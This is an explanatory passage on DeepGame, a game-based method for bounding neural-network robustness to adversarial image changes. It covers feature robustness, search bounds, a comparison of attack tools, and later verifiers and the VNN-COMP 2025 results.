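FR(x) = max over features λ of min over changes within λ of [size of the change + FR(altered image)].

The value is zero once the image is adversarial. If Player I can choose a feature in which no change within the allowed distance d fools the network, it is set slightly above d.

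Wu gives an example with a picture divided into sky, trees, a cat and grass. For simplicity, it measures distance by counting changed pixels (the L0 distance, which the Lipschitz guarantees do not cover). The safe radius is 2. An attacker confined to one feature needs three changes in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. All four numbers exceed 2 because the smallest alteration combines pixels from different features. Player I chooses the grass, so the feature robustness is 5.

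An attacker who may change four pixels can therefore fool the network if the pixels can be anywhere in the image, but not if they must be in the grass. With seven changes, the attacker can fool the network whichever feature the changes are confined to. The comparison can also show that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture. Wu was partly motivated by well-trained networks that gave more weight to background pixels than to the main object.

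In this example, Player I chooses a feature once and keeps it. The formal game lets Player I choose again after every step, which can change the result. Suppose an image has two features of two pixels each, and the network makes a mistake whenever both pixels of either feature have changed by one step. An attacker confined to one feature needs two changes. If Player I switches features after the first change, Player II has to make the second change in the other feature and needs a third change to complete a pair. The game's value is then 3, while the formula above gives 2 because it allows Player II to change several pixels in one move. Wu's theorem that the two values are always equal on the grid is therefore incorrect for single-step moves. In the reported experiments, DeepGame bounded each feature separately, which matches the version where Player I keeps the same feature.

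Alpha-beta pruning, a method long used in programs for two-player games, reduces the work of computing this value. It tracks alpha, the best result Player I has secured so far, and beta, the smallest alteration Player II has found in the feature under examination. Suppose the search first finds that the grass needs five changes, so alpha is 5. It then turns to the sky and finds an adversarial example with three changes, so beta is 3. Because further search of the sky could only lower beta, Player I will never prefer the sky to the grass, and the search can skip the rest of the sky.

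The order of the search affects how much work pruning saves. If the search starts with the sky, alpha is only 3, and it must then examine the trees thoroughly because they might need more than 3. Pruning saves work on weak features, but proving that a feature is strong still requires checking every smaller alteration inside it.

A single feature can give a lower bound on feature robustness. If the search shows that any adversarial example in the trees needs at least four changes, the value is at least 4. An upper bound requires an adversarial example in every feature, because Player I could choose any of them. If Monte Carlo tree search finds examples with four changes in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat and six in the grass, the value is at most 6.

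Wu's error bound for feature robustness uses the same condition on τ as the bound for the safe radius, so it too can apply only where the ball contains no adversarial example. Alpha-beta pruning also lacks the heuristic that A* uses to certify a radius around the original image. By itself, the lower bound from alpha-beta pruning rules out adversarial examples at the grid points but not between them.

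## Measured results in 2020 and later work on the same problems

In the 2020 experiments, DeepGame's upper and lower bounds on the safe radius stayed far apart. The gap was clearest for a handwritten 4 from MNIST. Wu and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, while A* gave a lower bound of 0.012, about 237 times smaller.

An alteration of L2 length 2.84 is about as large as turning eight pixels from black to white (√8 ≈ 2.83). An alteration of length 0.012 is invisible, about the same as changing one pixel by three of the 256 grey levels in an image file, or nine pixels by one level each.

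Wu and colleagues do not state the step size or the Lipschitz constants behind these figures, so readers cannot check whether 0.012 covers the images between grid points. The grid condition must have failed somewhere within a radius of 2.84, because that ball contains an adversarial example. It is also unclear whether the search improved on the simple Lipschitz argument, which gives 0.012 after a single run of the network if the digit's confidence margin was close to 1 and the two constants added up to about 83.

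Running more rounds to close the gap was impractical, because each round of tree search took minutes, and a round of A* took minutes at first but could take hours once the tree had grown. Wu and colleagues also divided the digit into ten features and let the search alter two of them, then more, up to all ten. Every run had the same budget of 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 rounds of A*. The gap widened as they added features, as expected, since the number of grid images grows exponentially.

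### Bounds on feature robustness

The bounds were closer in the competitive game, where Player I picks the feature that is hardest to exploit. Wu and colleagues divided a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into ten features, ranked by how strongly they affect the network's output. After one round, the upper bound on the L2 change needed to exploit the hardest feature was 2.38. Better adversarial examples lowered it to 1.94 and, after the third round, to 1.75. The paper gives the lower bound as 0.48 in one place and 0.56 in another, so the final upper bound is three to four times the lower bound.

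This problem is easier, since each search covers one feature instead of the whole image, and the lower bound applies only to grid images. The ship also shows how much the two measures can differ. In three of its features, changing a single colour value fooled the network. Its safe radius is therefore at most 1, the largest possible change to one value, while its feature robustness could be as high as 1.75.

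Another test used a speed-limit sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The network for this benchmark has 571,723 parameters, according to Huang. In five of the sign's ten features, changing one pixel was enough to fool the network. In at least one other feature, tree search found no adversarial example within the allowed distance, and Wu and colleagues called that feature robust, although a failed search does not prove robustness. Small features took seconds to minutes to search, and large ones could take hours.

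### DeepGame as an attack

DeepGame did better at finding adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same networks and a ten-minute time limit for every tool. One was L0-TRE, by Ruan, Wu, Huang and others, which searches for changes to very few pixels. The averages below cover images that the network originally classified correctly and for which the tool found an adversarial example.

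| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, DeepGame changed the fewest pixels, 14% fewer than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and took about a quarter of the time. Wu lists a limit of 100 iterations for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a longer run might have matched DeepGame's pixel count. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame and was about 20 times faster. The CIFAR-10 network classified 99.83% of its training images correctly but only 78.30% of its test images, so these pixel counts may not hold for better networks.

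These results came from a version of DeepGame without its guarantee. The step size was 1, so every change set a value to 0 or 1. The search was A* with its heuristic multiplied by a constant, which steers it towards images whose confidence margin is close to zero. This finds adversarial examples sooner, but the heuristic is no longer admissible, so the first example found may not be the nearest. The features came from a map of the network's sensitivity to each pixel. The table is therefore evidence for a search guided by sensitivity, but not for the lower bounds, Monte Carlo tree search or SIFT.

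SafeCV, which uses SIFT, needed twice as many changes on MNIST as the 14.1 that Wicker and colleagues reported in 2018. The later test used a different network, and SafeCV ran for an average of 12 seconds per image instead of a minute. JSMA also did much worse than in the earlier comparison, where its two variants averaged 17 and 20 changes, so the new set-up may have been harder for both methods.

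According to Wu's settings, the DLV row reports a two-player tree search over SIFT features, so the method is closely related to SafeCV despite the different name. DLV changed fewer than half as many pixels as SafeCV on MNIST but took three minutes per image. None of these runs changed only the features, so the contribution of SIFT remains unmeasured.

### Pixel counts, video and text

L0-TRE can also produce lower bounds for the L0 distance, which DeepGame's Lipschitz guarantee does not cover. It examines changes to every set of t pixels. If none of these changes alters the network's classification, the L0 safe radius is at least t + 1. The number of sets grows quickly with t. An MNIST image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples.

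Wu used this method, with t up to 2, to compare seven MNIST networks by their average safe radius over 1,000 images. The deepest network was more accurate than a much simpler one but less robust. Adding convolutional layers with ReLUs seemed to improve robustness, while adding batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, seemed to reduce it. Seven networks are too few to establish general rules, but this comparison shows that test accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness.

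Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, adapted the cooperative game to video. Player I picks an optical flow, a map of how each pixel appears to move between two neighbouring frames, and Player II alters values in that map. A gradient-based search computes the upper bound and A* computes the lower bound. Wu's thesis reports upper and lower L2 bounds of 5,670.31 and 52.95 for a hammer throw clip, a ratio of about 107, and 2,100.45 and 146.61 for a gymnastics clip, a ratio of about 14. Computing the gradient took around 30 minutes per frame.

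The argument for these lower bounds is incomplete. The grid consists of altered optical flows, but the Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change when the frames are altered. Wu notes that the relation between distances in flows and distances in frames depends on how one computes the flow, but does not derive it.

In a brightness test on the hammer-throw clip, Wu reports that brightening whole frames cannot change the network's answer if the total L2 change is below 548.68. Each frame has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so brightening one frame by one level is an L2 change of √150,528, or about 388. Brightening two frames by one level gives √2 × 388, or about 549. These figures match the two lower bounds in the thesis, 387.97 and 548.68. If brightness changes in whole levels, the larger bound covers only five altered clips, each with one of the five frames one level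 brighter.

Some of the same researchers later used other kinds of verifier to obtain their guarantees. Emanuele La Malfa, Wu, Kwiatkowska and others extended the safe radius to text in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020). They altered text by replacing words and measured the distance between the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. They kept Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds but replaced A* with linear bounding, which today's leading verifiers also use.

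Wu then worked with Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, on *VeriX* (2022), a system for explaining a network's answers. It looks for a set of pixels such that, as long as they keep their values, changing the others by up to a chosen amount cannot alter the classification, and it uses a constraint solver to check this. Unlike feature robustness, which measures how much one part of an image can change without altering the classification, VeriX identifies the parts that can change safely together. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) cites VeriX and a 2024 follow-up that uses verified explanations to detect wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs.

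### How verifiers work now

Bound propagation, the method behind several leading verifiers, tracks a whole region of images through the network. The verifier starts with a range for every pixel and works out the possible range of each unit's input, layer by layer. Where a ReLU could be either active or inactive, the verifier replaces its bent graph with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

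Suppose a ReLU's input z is between −1 and 3. Its output is then between 0 and ¾(z + 1). The upper bound is exact at both ends of the range, but at z = 0 it allows an output of 0.75 when the true value is 0. Combining such linear bounds gives a lower limit on the confidence margin across the whole region. If that limit is above zero, the region contains no adversarial example.

If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split a ReLU into its two cases, as Reluplex does, then check both and split again where necessary. This procedure, called branch and bound, can still take exponential time, but good bounds let the verifier settle many cases after few splits.

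*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies a form of Monte Carlo tree search to branch-and-bound verification. Its tool, ABONN, estimates how likely each subproblem is to contain an adversarial example and explores the more likely ones first. Each node in the tree is a set of images, and its branches together cover that set, so proving every branch safe proves the whole region safe. In DeepGame's tree, each node is a single image, so the search needs a grid and a Lipschitz constant to cover the images in between.

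Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compare current tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or adversarial example and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, came first of the seven ranked tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

The main track included CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a network for small ImageNet pictures with 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 input values. The time limits for all cases in a benchmark could total at most six hours, for example 3.6 minutes for each of 100 cases. An additional track included the much larger VGG16 and covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

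Newer architectures are still difficult to verify. The benchmark's organisers shrank the competition's two vision transformers to make verification feasible. The models had only two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Verifiers had 100 seconds per case to determine whether changing every value in an image by up to 1/255 could alter its classification. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

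### The case for the game today

Wu argued that the game-based method could handle large networks, while Reluplex gave exact guarantees only for small ones. The method needs only a Lipschitz constant, and both its bounds improve the longer it runs.

Bound propagation has since weakened this argument. α,β-CROWN supports convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and many non-linear functions. It also uses the network's weights throughout the calculation, whereas DeepGame's heuristic reduces them to a few constants that must hold in the worst case.

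A tester can also narrow the range for the safe radius by running a current verifier on regions of different sizes. If the tester starts with bounds of 0.012 and 2.84 and checks the midpoint each time, eight conclusive answers would reduce the gap to about 0.011, though the verifier may run out of time first.

The competition results are not directly comparable with DeepGame's L2 figures because the competition's robustness tests usually use the L-infinity distance, which limits the change to each value separately. But an L-infinity proof can also give an L2 guarantee. If a verifier proved the handwritten 4 safe when every pixel may change by up to 0.012, or about three grey levels, the proof would cover the whole L2 ball that DeepGame reported as safe and many more images.

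Black-box testing remains useful when the tester has no access to the weights, but it cannot provide this kind of proof. SobolBox, a black-box tool in the 2025 competition, samples points across the region and then refines the most extreme results. It came last of the seven ranked tools, and its "safe" verdicts are, in its own description, "high-confidence but unsound".

Most of this work concerns the area around one input at a time. Huang ended the slides on the game-based method with broader goals: the robustness of a network as a whole, its Lipschitz continuity, the mutual information between its parts (how much one reveals about another), and ways to interpret its behaviour. In 2020, Huang and seven co-authors, including Wu and Ruan, published a survey of neural network safety covering verification, testing, attacks, defences and interpretability.
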